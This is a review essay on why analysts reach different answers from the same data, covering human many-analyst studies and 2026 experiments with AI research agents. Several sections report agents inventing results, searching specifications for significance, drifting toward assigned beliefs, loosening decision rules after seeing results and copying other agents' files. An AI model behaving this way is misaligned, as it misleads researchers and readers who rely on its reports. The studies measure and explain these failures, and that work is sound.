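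The size of the gap depends heavily on the adjustments. Without them, the average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams, a difference of 0.033. Miao and colleagues, who compared 42 human teams with a stated position on immigration, put the difference at 0.028, which they interpret as 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share. In the teams' z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error, where 1.96 marks significance), the gap was only 0.6. The difference was clearer in the share of estimates that were negative and significant, which was 11.9% for anti-immigration teams and 2.8% for pro-immigration teams.

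Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced Borjas and Breznau's numbers but disputed their conclusion. They argue that the way Borjas and Breznau coded disciplines in effect excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis. If a regression gives each discipline category its own baseline, a category with only one team provides no information about the effect of ideology. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding, the gap was no longer statistically significant. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post that quotes their comment at length, they estimated 84 models, and only Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants gave a significant positive result.

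In their own robustness check, Borjas and Breznau had run 883 models and found an effect with p < 0.10 in 88% of them. In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), they say that the coding-error claim is false and that nothing in the comment warrants a correction. Both sides agree that the gap is large because of the adjustment for discipline. Borjas and Breznau defend the adjustment on the grounds that disciplines differ in both methods and politics. Auspurg and Brüderl answer that an association that appears only after adjustment is often a sign of a badly specified model, and that the original paper gives no theoretical reason to expect such an association here.

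Two groups of competent researchers thus ran many models on the same data and reported nearly opposite levels of robustness, because they disagreed about which models to include. The ideological gap between human teams is at best a tentative finding. It rests on nine anti-immigration teams, and nobody assigned the researchers their beliefs, so other differences between the teams could also explain it. Borjas and Breznau call their evidence exploratory.

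### Different questions or weak analyses

Critics say that teams in many-analyst studies are often estimating different things, in which case their different results aren't a disagreement. In the red-card data, a team that adjusts for playing position compares defenders with defenders. A team that doesn't adjust will also count any difference that arises because players with darker skin more often play in positions that draw red cards. These are different estimands, and both estimates could be correct. In *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* (2021), Auspurg and Brüderl reanalysed the red-card data and concluded that the vague research question was the main reason for the spread in results. They found that results varied only within a narrow range when they used a precise estimand and a causal argument for each control variable.

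Some of the analyses were also weak. At least five teams treated the player-referee pairs as independent observations, although each player and each referee appears in many pairs. One of these teams gave a 95% interval of 1.20 to 1.21 and another gave 1.70 to 1.72. Both intervals are implausibly narrow, and they can't both be right for the same quantity. Ten teams initially adjusted for a player's league or club, although the dataset recorded only his current one, not the one he was playing in when he received his red cards. One team leader found that this adjustment may explain some teams' null results. The organisers asked the ten teams to rerun their models without it and let them decide which version to submit.

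It is less clear how much of the spread would disappear if all the analyses were good. Silberzahn and colleagues had the analysts rate one another's methods before knowing the results. The median odds ratio was 1.31 for teams with consistently good ratings and 1.28 for the rest, with about the same spread in both groups. A second review by specialists in each technique found no correlation between their confidence in an analysis and its estimate (r = −0.03). But in the finance study, teams whose work was better rated or more reproducible differed less from one another. In the immigration study, reviewers who had not seen the results gave higher scores to moderate teams than to teams at either political extreme. Borjas and Breznau point out that this may only mean reviewers prefer conventional methods, which need not be the most accurate.

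*The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein, Portner and co-authors, 2025) tested the objection more directly by having 146 teams estimate the effect of the same policy three times. The first time, the teams had few constraints. The second time, they had to follow a shared research design, and the third time, they also received pre-cleaned data. The paper measured spread by the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the estimates.

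| What the teams shared | Interquartile range of the estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Raw data and the question | 3.1 percentage points |
| Also a research design | 4.0 percentage points |
| Also cleaned data | 2.4 percentage points |

The shared design did not reduce the spread, largely because the teams did not follow it exactly. Cleaned data reduced it, but more than three-quarters of the original spread remained. These results are evidence against the view that disagreement comes mainly from vague questions. They also suggest that decisions about data cleaning, which papers seldom describe in full, matter as much as the choice of statistical model. Results also varied widely when Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts a fixed estimand.

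The estimand objection is a fair criticism of anyone who cites the red-card study as proof that social science can't answer questions, but it is less reassuring about selective reporting. Published papers often pose questions as loosely as the red-card study did, and a researcher who can switch estimands without telling the reader has more results to choose from. If Auspurg and Brüderl are right, the remedy is to make researchers state the estimand before they see the results.

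### Published work, where the result matters

Many-analyst studies show how much defensible analyses can differ, but they are poorly suited to showing how researchers choose among them, because the organisers normally see only what each team submits. Borjas and Breznau say that the immigration data contain no record of which specifications the teams tried and discarded, or why. In their sample of 20, Alizadeh and colleagues found that teams delivered about 1.8 times as many models as their registered designs implied, a hint that the teams did not keep to their plans. The final reports do not show how many more models the teams ran.

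The participants also had little to gain from any particular answer. The red-card teams knew that their analyses would be public and that the project did not depend on a significant result. The immigration teams were not writing papers of their own. A researcher whose job or next grant depends on a publishable finding has a stronger motive to search for an analysis that produces one, so these teams' choices may be a poor guide to ordinary practice.

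Reanalyses of published papers come closer to that setting. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently re-examined one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. The studies were sampled at random within strata, so the selection did not depend on which papers critics found suspicious. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave an effect size within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. However, 74% reached the same conclusion as the original study, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect.

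Brodeur and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, examined 110 articles published in 2022 and 2023 in leading journals that require authors to share their data and code. Independent researchers could reproduce about 85% of the published results from the authors' own files. They then changed the analyses in ways they considered reasonable, and 72% of the originally significant estimates remained significant in the same direction.

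| What the reanalysis changed | Share still significant in the same direction | Number of reanalyses |
|---|---|---|
| Control variables | 78% | 973 |
| Measure of the main explanatory variable | 78% | 160 |
| Estimation method | 76% | 348 |
| Method for calculating uncertainty | 74% | 121 |
| Sample | 64% | 966 |
| Measure of the outcome | 45% | 96 |
| All reanalyses | 72% | 2,695 |

Results were most fragile when the reanalysts measured the outcome differently, for example by sorting a continuous variable into categories. This finding comes from only 96 reanalyses, all in economics. Changing the sample also affected results a great deal, and such changes are easy to justify with a sentence about outliers or missing data.

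The 72% figure may overstate the robustness of the wider literature. Brodeur and colleagues did not choose the articles at random, and journals that enforce data sharing probably publish more careful work than those that don't. More experienced reanalysts also found lower robustness, so a uniformly experienced group would probably have reported a lower figure. The figure could also be too low, because reanalysts can search for null results in the same way that authors can search for significant ones. The organisers warned participants against this, and only 3.6% of the teams said they had picked a paper because they doubted its main results.

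The median reanalysed effect was 99% of the published effect, so the typical published estimate was not much larger than those from nearby specifications. But nearly all of these checks used the original data and started from the original code. They can show that a result depends on an unusual analytic choice but not that it comes from an unusual sample, because every reanalysis of the same data shares that sample's chance errors.

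The distribution of test statistics gives more direct evidence of selection. In the published articles, the number of results jumps just above the significance threshold. There would be no reason for a jump at that point if authors and journals had reported results regardless of significance. The jump disappears in the reanalyses of the same articles. The pattern can't show whether authors searched for significant results or editors rejected papers without them, since either would produce the same jump.

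## AI analysts given the same dataset many times

Many-analyst studies with people take months to organise. With research agents, an experimenter can also assign beliefs to the analysts and have them repeat the work with no memory of the first attempt, which isn't possible with people. Bertran and colleagues started thousands of agents on the same data, varied their instructions, and kept a full transcript of each agent's work.

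### Three questions and 4,946 runs

The agents worked on three questions:

- whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, using the data from the human study by Silberzahn and colleagues
- whether AI assistance makes programmers take longer over coding tasks, using data from a randomised trial
- whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that better match the ideological label they give themselves, using American election surveys

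Bertran and colleagues fixed the estimand for each question, which deals with a common objection to the human studies. In the red-card data, for example, every agent had to report the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card, so results could not differ merely because one agent had chosen an odds ratio. The agents still decided how to clean the data, how to handle missing values, which controls to include and which model to fit.

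The questions also differ in how far an agent could answer from memory. The red-card findings are famous and probably in the models' training data. The programming trial dates from 2025, and Bertran and colleagues reversed the direction of its hypothesis as a further precaution. They considered the risk of recall lowest for the television question.

Four models did the analyses: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder 480B and Qwen3 235B. All four date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. Each run could last up to an hour and produced code, a written report, one main estimate with its 95% interval and p-value, and a verdict of "supported" or "not supported". Inconclusive results counted as "not supported".

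A separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 then audited each run. It read the whole transcript, including the code and its output, and scored the work on criteria such as whether the analysis targeted the right estimand and whether the conclusion followed from the estimate. Of the 4,946 runs, 3,303 (67%) passed. The rest had faults such as invented results, the wrong estimand or no measure of uncertainty.

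A "sound" run in this experiment is therefore one in which a language model found no serious fault. This auditor did not reliably detect when an agent got the direction of its own result backwards, for instance by declaring the hypothesis supported when the estimate pointed the other way. The error occurred in less than 1% of runs, and Bertran and colleagues corrected these verdicts with a simple rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction.

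### How to read the specification curve

Bertran and colleagues show the results for each question as a specification curve, a chart with two panels. In the upper panel, each dot is the estimate from one run, and a vertical bar shows its 95% interval. The estimates increase from left to right, and the colour of each dot shows the verdict. The lower panel has rows for the options open to the agents, such as different regression methods. A mark directly below a dot means the run used that option.

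Each column shows how one agent reached its estimate, and each row shows whether an option goes with particular results. If the marks in a row bunch at the right-hand end, runs that used that option tended to get high estimates. If they spread evenly, the option probably made little difference.

On the television question, estimates from sound runs ranged from negative to positive, so the agents disagreed about the direction of the association as well as its size. They differed in how many controls they used, how they calculated standard errors, and whether they combined survey years. Estimates also varied widely on the other two questions. Some agents fitted linear models to the red-card data and others fitted logistic ones, and in the programming trial they disagreed about how to handle recorded times of zero.

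All the dots on such a curve come from one sample rather than separate studies, so they share the same chance errors, and a curve that lies entirely above zero can still be wrong. The proportion of dots above zero isn't the probability that the effect is positive, because it depends on how often these four models happened to choose each option, and other models would have produced a different proportion.

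### Which instructions changed the verdict

Each agent had one of five personas. The standard persona was an instruction to do a rigorous and transparent analysis. The negative persona added that the agent suspected the hypothesis was false. The positive persona added that the agent was already convinced of the hypothesis and that the analysis was the final piece of evidence for a paper in a top journal.

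The other two personas went much further. The confirmation-seeking persona described the task as a stress test and told the agent to search exhaustively through specifications, use one-sided tests, and lead with the most supportive result it could defend. The agent also had to say in its report that the analysis was exploratory. The strong version told the agent not to mention the stress test in its report and added, in capital letters, that the agent's primary goal was to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis.

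The share of "supported" verdicts was higher under the strong confirmation-seeking persona than under the negative one, by 34 percentage points on the television question and 66 points on the programming trial. Verdicts differed only modestly between the negative and positive personas. Telling the agents to search for support thus influenced them much more than calling a hypothesis plausible or implausible. The confirmation-seeking personas also lowered the p-values in the red-card and programming data, but on the television question every persona produced a broad range of p-values.

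The 66-point gap measures how agents respond when explicitly told to search, so it provides little evidence of what they do when nobody asks them to. Some of the gap may also be mechanical, because a one-sided test halves the p-value of any estimate in the predicted direction. With the same persona, support rates also differed substantially among the four models in the red-card and programming data, though less on the television question.

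The audit removed many of the runs that had searched for support:

| Share of runs that failed the audit | Negative | Standard | Positive | Confirmation-seeking | Strong confirmation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% | 5% | 3% | 41% | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21% | 29% | 21% | 39% | 32% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% | 19% | 17% | 33% | 57% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31% | 29% | 31% | 82% | 84% |
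| All models | 21% | 23% | 22% | 53% | 57% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, but it was also the auditor, and it may have been lenient towards work that resembled its own.

Excluding the failed runs narrowed the gap between the personas but did not close it. Even with the strong confirmation-seeking persona, 43% of runs passed the audit, so a user would need a little over two attempts on average to get a report that passed. The auditor could also see the search in the transcript, whereas most readers have only the final report and would presumably catch fewer of these runs.

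The experiment shows that one person can rerun an agent on the same data and get opposing results that each pass an audit. It doesn't measure how often people then pick the result they like, because Bertran and colleagues counted every run. But picking would take little effort. In the immigration experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code (Opus 4.7) declared the hypothesis supported in 10% of its runs with a neutral prompt. At that rate, a user who ran it ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one "supported" verdict without writing a biased prompt, and 22 runs would raise the chance to 90%.

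Results vary less when agents start from a detailed plan. Bertran and colleagues gave some agents one human team's written specification from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, and the choices the specification left open did not change the conclusion.

### The same prompt, ten times over

Bertran and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1.0 because they wanted variety. Temperature controls how readily a model picks a less likely next word, and at zero the model should nearly always pick the most likely one. Lowering the temperature would be an obvious remedy to try when runs disagree.

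Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tested six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2, Gemini Flash 3 and Gemini Pro 3. Each model received its instructions either as one prompt or as five in sequence. The models ran at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, except GPT-5-mini, which allows only its default of 1. Ten runs of each combination gave 480 attempts.

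The task was one a manager might give a junior analyst. The models had to combine 12 yearly files of public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, identify who had been reappointed, calculate a reappointment rate for each organisation and year, and regress that rate on the number of appointments. Nobody gave the models a persona or asked for a particular answer.

Even at temperature zero, runs with identical settings sometimes gave different results. The regression slopes varied in size and sign. They fell into clusters, which suggests that the models processed the data in a few distinct ways. Most of the differences arose before the regression, when the models sorted the records, broke ties and dealt with missing organisation names. The prompt did not fully specify these steps, and a change in sort order could change which appointment counted as a person's first.

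The conclusions varied less than the slopes. Most runs gave a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) near zero, in line with a human analysis. A few of the single-prompt runs gave a t-statistic above two in absolute value, the usual rough threshold for significance, but none of the runs with five separate prompts did. Someone who kept rerunning the single prompt could therefore eventually have reported a significant relationship, even though nearly all the other runs showed none.

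The single prompt was also more likely to produce a finished analysis, because an error in any of the five separate steps stopped the later ones. Gemini Flash 3 completed every attempt with one prompt but none with five, where it got a file path wrong each time. Failures like this can also lead to selective reporting if a user reruns whatever crashes or looks odd and keeps whatever looks reasonable, because the user's expectations then influence which result is kept.

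The study covers one dataset, and the models wrote their code in a single attempt, without seeing any results. Agents that can inspect their output might correct some of these inconsistencies, but newer agents still vary. In *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents on 16 tasks in biological image analysis, scores differed by more than 0.2 across three attempts in 40% of agent-task pairs. Five of the six agents scored within 0.04 of one another when only the best of the three attempts counted, but their scores differed by 0.18 when only the worst counted. Publishing only the best attempt would have hidden most of the difference in reliability. These tasks have known answers, so the variation reflects mistakes more than defensible alternative analyses. But a user without the answers would have struggled to tell good runs from bad, because neither the time taken nor an AI judge's rating of the process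 showed which results were correct.

### Agents and 164 human finance teams

Unlike these experiments, *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) compares agents with a large group of people who had the same task. It uses the finance study in which 164 human teams analysed the same 720 million trades in futures on the EURO STOXX 50, a European share index. The teams estimated how six features of the market had changed over time. Huang and colleagues gave the same instructions to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and collected 158 sets of results.

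The exchange's confidentiality rules meant that the model could not see the data. It wrote code from a description of the files, and a local computer ran the code. The model revised the code only if it crashed or left results missing. The experiment therefore shows the model's default choices, before any estimate could influence them.

The table gives the results in per cent per year. The middle 80% is the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the estimates, and the middle half is the distance between the 25th and 75th.

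| Feature of the market | Median, agents | Median, humans | Middle half, agents | Middle half, humans | Middle 80%, agents | Middle 80%, humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −0.2 | −1.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 7.5 | 27.3 |
| Realised spread (a trading cost) | −0.2 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.7 | −3.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Realised spread for clients | −0.8 | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 16.2 | 27.1 |
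| Share of client trades made as market orders | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 120.2 | 2.5 |
| Clients' trading revenue | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 21.4 | 11.5 | 248.5 |

The agents' and human teams' estimates had significantly different distributions for every feature except the realised spread. The middle 80% of estimates covered a narrower range for the agents than for the humans on five of the six features, partly because the human teams produced many more extreme values. The middle half covered a narrower range for the agents on only three features, the same range on one and a wider range on two. The agents' estimates for market orders varied far more than the humans' did, and a tenth of the agents reported growth of at least 120% a year.

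To explain the differences, Huang and colleagues classified each analysis by the option used at each main decision, then calculated the estimate that each combination of options would give. With these calculated estimates, the middle half of the agents' results covered a narrower range for all six features. Even the large spread on market orders disappeared, so it probably came from coding details that the classification does not cover.

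The choice of statistical model accounts for much of the gap. To estimate a yearly trend, an analyst can fit a straight line through the values or average the percentage changes from one period to the next. Huang and colleagues give detailed counts for market efficiency and for clients' share of volume. All 158 agents fitted a line for both measures, while only about 35% of the human teams did so and nearly 60% averaged the percentage changes.

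The agents also seldom used daily data. For market efficiency, 1% did, compared with 32% of the human teams. They skipped optional data cleaning too. About a third of the human teams trimmed or capped outliers and about a quarter dropped the opening or closing minutes of the trading day, but no agent did either. An agent that cannot see the data has less reason to remove outliers, so this difference might shrink if the agents had full access.

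Huang and colleagues call any departure from the human results an "AI error", but they take no position on who was right. The agents did better in one respect, because none of them averaged daily percentage changes and compounded the result over a year. That method can badly distort the estimate, and it produced many of the extreme human values for market efficiency. Low-quality human work does not seem to explain why the typical AI and human estimates differ, since the medians for the best human teams were close to those for all teams, although only eight teams met the standard for "best".

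### Whether agents vary more or less than people

The finance comparison suggests that agents are more alike than people, and results like this are behind the worry that AI will make research more uniform. The strongest evidence against that worry comes from Alizadeh and colleagues, who compared agents with human teams on the immigration question. Claude Code (Opus 4.7) produced an average of 53 estimates per run, Codex (GPT-5.5) 18, and the human teams 16. To compare methods, Alizadeh and colleagues coded 174 possible decisions for each statistical model. They measured the similarity of two models by dividing the number of decisions both made by the number at least one made.

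The median similarity between two models from the same group was about 0.45 for both the human teams and Claude Code, so the two groups were about equally varied by this measure. Codex was more uniform, at 0.70. In roughly 857,000 comparisons between models from different groups, no pair matched on all 174 decisions.

However, the agents' analyses varied in different places from the human teams'. Half of the Claude Code runs used the same 13 countries as the original published study, compared with a quarter of the human teams. Multilevel models appeared in 25% of the human teams' work, 5% of Claude Code's runs and none of Codex's. But Claude Code's main analysis usually included both the number of immigrants and the yearly inflow in one model, which none of the 342 human models did.

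Varying the methods did not always change the results. In Claude Code's output, 77% of estimates had a 95% interval that included zero, compared with 58.5% for the human teams, and 4% were positive and significant, compared with 19%. A user looking for evidence that immigration raises support for social policy would have found less to choose from in Claude Code's output than in the human teams' work, even though Claude Code fitted three times as many models per run.

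The amount of variation also depends on how much the question leaves open. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trades and quotes for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A hundred of the agents ran on Sonnet 4.6 and 50 on Opus 4.6. When asked how trading volume had changed, agents that measured it in dollars typically found that it grew 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares typically found that it fell 4.6% a year. This choice explained 95% of the variation between agents. Both answers can be correct because the fund's price rose over the period, so the agents partly disagreed about what to measure. But if an agent reports only one measure, the reader can't tell that the other shows the opposite trend.

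A smaller choice also reversed the direction of a result. Some agents measured market efficiency by autocorrelation, which shows how strongly one price movement predicts the next. Those that used its absolute value found a median rise of 1.6% a year, while those that kept the sign found a fall of 0.6%.

For four of the six questions, the interquartile range of the agents' estimates was more than three times the typical standard error. If the estimates were normally distributed with an interquartile range of three standard errors, the highest of ten runs would be about 3.4 standard errors above the average run. This is only a rough guide because the actual estimates fall into clusters, but it shows that choosing among a few runs can change a result by more than the reported sampling error.

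Much of this variation came from differences between models. Among the Sonnet agents, 87% measured efficiency by autocorrelation, while every Opus agent used a variance ratio, which compares price variability over long and short intervals. Gao and Xiao also ran 35 Codex agents on GPT-5.2-codex and GPT-5.3-codex, and 34 of them measured volume in shares. The middle half of the volume estimates spanned 1.7 percentage points among these agents, compared with 10.7 among the Claude agents. Switching models therefore gives a researcher a wider choice of answers than rerunning a single model, which may produce consistent ones.

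A wide spread of estimates gives a selective user more to pick from, but a narrow one can give readers false confidence in a result. Suppose a reader doubts a published estimate and reruns the agent 50 times to check it. If all 50 runs use the same default method, they will agree, and the reader may conclude that the result is robust even though many human researchers would have used another method and got another answer.

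Agreement reached after discussion doesn't mean much either. When Gao and Xiao gave the agents written reviews from other AI models, 42% of the agents changed a measure, but the spread of estimates hardly changed. They then showed the agents the five top-rated reports. Among agents that converged on the same kind of measure, the spread fell by 80–99%, mostly because the agents copied what they had read. For trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. In trial runs without strict isolation, agents had also found and copied one another's files.

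Using models from several companies helps, since Claude and Codex agents tended to choose different measures of volume, but it won't expose a tendency that the models share. All 150 Claude agents fitted a trend line, as GPT-5.2 had in the European data. Gao and Xiao note that their instructions, which asked for an average yearly change, may have encouraged this. A reader who reran both companies' agents on these questions would probably never have seen the method that most of the human teams used.

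## Agents given a belief or pressed for a result

Rerunning an agent produces a range of answers but gives the user no control over which way they lean. The user can try to steer them through the prompt by giving the agent a belief about the question, mentioning the hoped-for result, or asking outright for a significant finding. Several groups tested such prompts in 2026. They disagree about whether a belief is enough to change an agent's results, and much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how they organised the agents' work.

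### Opposing beliefs and one reported model

Miao and colleagues tested beliefs on four questions to which human researchers have published conflicting answers:

- whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, using surveys of about 152,000 people
- whether coffee affects health, using an American survey of adults' diets and medical measurements
- whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, using surveys of about 51,000 American high-school students
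- whether the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body-mass index, using data on 5,912 people

They wrote two opposing personas for each question, paraphrasing positions real researchers have taken. One immigration persona was a scientist who wanted much tougher immigration laws and thought the evidence generally showed that immigration undermines support for redistribution. The other wanted the laws relaxed and thought immigration might even increase support for social programmes. The coffee personas also disagreed about the direction of the effect. For social media and gut bacteria, one persona believed there was an effect and the other doubted it. Every persona ended with the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, and none specified a particular result.

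Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, fitted ten models in each of ten rounds. It had to vary the outcome, exposure measure, statistical method, sample, time period, variable construction and controls. Before each new round, it wrote down what it would change and why. At the end, it shortlisted ten of its 100 models, chose one as its main finding, and wrote a clean script that reproduced only that model.

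Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents for each persona on each question, producing 160 reports. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, or less than two cents per model. All 160 runs cost about $270, and a user who wanted 20 reports from one side of a dispute would pay about $34. A different system, Codex running GPT-5.4, screened the reports for serious methodological errors. The results below cover the 137 that passed.

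On the immigration question, agents with the pro-immigration persona reported effects that averaged 0.020 higher than those from the anti-immigration agents, which is 72% of the 0.028 gap between human teams. The other three questions showed the same pattern, with pro-coffee agents finding coffee more beneficial than anti-coffee agents did, and believers in the effects of social media or gut bacteria reporting larger effects than sceptics.

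The 72% figure is only a rough comparison. Miao and colleagues sorted the human teams by how strongly they believed that immigration reduces support for social policy, and labelled the believers "anti-immigration". But a researcher can expect that effect and still favour immigration, whereas the personas combined the expectation with the political view. The human gap is also tentative, so the comparison supports little more than the claim that the two gaps are similar in size.

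The average z-statistics of the two agent personas differed by 5.7, compared with a gap of 0.6 for the human teams. At least one persona's average must therefore lie 2.85 or more from zero, well past the threshold for significance. A typical report from that persona would have looked like strong evidence to a reader.

Miao and colleagues then removed any real effect from the immigration data by shuffling the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey wave. They left attitudes and the other variables unchanged, so any remaining link between immigration and attitudes was due to chance. Agents with opposing personas still reached opposing conclusions, with a gap of 0.008, or 40% of the gap on the real data. Sizeable chance patterns are possible even with 152,000 respondents because everyone in the same country and wave has the same immigration figure, which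 leaves only about 107 separate observations of immigration.

Similar gaps appeared when Codex with GPT-5.4 did the analyses, so the effect is not specific to Claude. They also appeared when Miao and colleagues required every agent to estimate the same quantity, the effect of the immigrant share of the population on a combined welfare score. The agents could still vary the sample, the controls and the statistical method, and this was enough to produce a gap.

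### How the gap grew over ten rounds

On all four questions, the gap between agents with opposing personas was near zero in the first round, when the agents had read their personas but had not seen any results. Miao and colleagues attribute the gap's growth between rounds one and ten to exploration. They attribute the further increase, from the round-ten average to the reported model, to selection. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on every question.

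The logs show that, as they explored, the pro-immigration agents tended to favour modelling options that gave more positive results. They had about twice the anti-immigration agents' odds of measuring immigration as a flow (net arrivals over a period), and lower odds of measuring it as a stock (the share of residents born abroad). After adjustment for other choices, the odds of a positive estimate were about five times as high for models that used flows, and about a ninth as high for models that used stocks. Across all the options that Miao and colleagues coded, the rank correlation between how positive an option's results were and how much the pro-immigration agents favoured it was 0.72.

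The agents' notes show how this can happen without any plan to mislead. Two agents with opposite personas fitted nearly the same simple regression and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded the estimates as consistent evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent wrote that the method "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and said it would next add controls for stable differences between countries and for survey wave.

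The pro-immigration agent's objection was sound, since countries with many immigrants also differ from others in many other ways. But the same objection applied to the anti-immigration agent's regression, and that agent did not raise it at this point. If an agent accepts welcome estimates and looks for faults in unwelcome ones, its search will drift towards its belief even if every criticism it makes is correct. A reviewer who reads only the final report can't see this, because the report gives the reasons for the chosen model but omits the cases where the same reasons would have counted against a result the agent kept.

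The pro-immigration agent proposed adding controls for stable country differences. Across all the logged models, these controls made a positive estimate, the result it favoured, somewhat less likely. So the agent need not have known which choices would help its case. It could have kept revising as long as the results looked wrong to it, much as a researcher with no stopping rule keeps collecting data.

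### Open requests for significance and respectable ones

A persona does not tell the agent what result is wanted. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), at Stanford University, tested direct pressure in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* They gave the two coding agents data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. They described the research in one of two ways and made one of four requests, which put increasing pressure on the agent to find a statistically significant result. They ran 640 sessions, an average of ten for each combination of agent, dataset, description and request.

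*Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) found that both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary prompts and even when the prompt openly asked for significant results, which the agents refused to produce, calling this scientific misconduct. But when the request presented a search through specifications as legitimate statistical practice, the agents searched systematically and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was larger for research designs that left the analyst more choices.

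Two measured false-positive rates fit the link with flexibility. He and colleagues found a rate of 11.1% with models that could change only the control variables, while Gunsilius and colleagues found 98% for GPT-6-Luna, which had many more choices. GPT-6-Luna was asked for a compelling, defensible finding, which sounds like an ordinary request from a supervisor, so the weakness that Asher and colleagues found in early 2026 can't be dismissed as a fault of older models.

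Refusals are a poor safeguard against selective reporting because honest and dishonest analysts may need the same computations. An honest analyst has good reason to run hundreds of specifications to show how much an estimate varies between them. A dishonest one can run the same set and publish only the highest estimate, and the agent may have no part in that decision. A test that counts how often agents refuse openly dishonest requests will therefore overstate the protection that refusals offer.

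### A stated belief in a task with a written plan

Alizadeh and colleagues also used the immigration question, and their agents barely reacted to being given a belief. They tested a belief prompt alongside the neutral prompt and the selective one, which told the agents to pick the results that best fitted the hypothesis. They again ran Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) 20 times each. The belief prompt opened by describing the agent as a social scientist who believed that immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher laws.

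The average effect for both agents was −0.008 standard deviations under the neutral prompt and −0.007 under the belief prompt, so the averages moved very slightly away from the stated belief. Verdicts of "supported" rose from two runs to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but these changes are small enough to be chance. For comparison, Alizadeh and colleagues split the human teams into thirds by their views on immigration policy. The average effect was −0.013 for the anti-immigration third and −0.001 for the middle third. The difference between these human groups is also small, so the comparison does not show that agents resist a belief that would sway people.

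The belief seemed to change the agents' methods, but in no consistent direction. Claude Code included more countries, and the share of its models per run that included each of Italy, Austria and Portugal rose by at least 35 percentage points. It also used controls for country and wave less often. Codex kept roughly the same countries and used those controls more often. Across 193 coded decisions, the two agents' changes were uncorrelated, and with 20 runs per prompt, none of the individual changes was statistically detectable. Neither agent moved towards the choices that Borjas and Breznau had linked to anti-immigration views among human teams.

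The selective prompt raised Claude Code's supportive verdicts from 10% to 90% but changed the estimates far less. The share of estimates that were negative and significant rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code, with overlapping confidence intervals, and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to plans that set no rule for what would count as support. Nine of Claude Code's 20 plans lacked such a rule under the neutral prompt, compared with 12 of 20 under the selective prompt. Among the runs without a rule, two of the nine neutral runs declared support, compared with at least ten of the 12 selective runs.

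This explanation seems incomplete given their own counts. Under the neutral prompt, two runs declared support, and neither was among the 11 with a rule. Under the selective prompt, 18 of the 20 runs declared support, including at least six of the eight with a rule, since only 12 runs had none. The drop from 11 plans with rules to eight is too small to account for 16 more supportive verdicts. A rule in the plan seems to have kept the prompt from changing the verdict only when the agent also applied it in the conclusion, which Claude Code mostly stopped doing under the selective prompt.

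Some agents reached supportive conclusions by getting around a standard. In one run, the agent decided after seeing the results that 16 of 18 effects pointing in the predicted direction amounted to support. The 18 effects came from the same survey data, so a single chance pattern could have tilted most of them the same way. In another run, the main analysis called for a test on a combined index, which was not significant, so the agent relied on a looser count instead. In a third, the agent stretched its threshold to include a result with p = 0.10.

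Codex responded differently. None of its neutral plans had a section on a decision rule, but three of its selective plans did. The selective plans also more often counted a significant negative effect of either the stock or the flow of immigrants as support. Such a rule gives the hypothesis two chances to pass and nearly doubles the false-positive rate if the tests are independent. Even so, only five of the 20 selective runs ended in support for the hypothesis.

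### A stated wish

A user may also mention a preferred result without giving the agent a belief or asking it to select anything. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested this case with artificial data, which let them compare each answer with the truth. The data covered monthly prices in six departments of 50 hospitals over five years, and 18 of the hospitals had merged. They included price rises of 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and no rise in the other three departments. The rises took effect gradually, so a competent analysis that averaged over all departments and the whole period after the merger would find an effect of about 2%.

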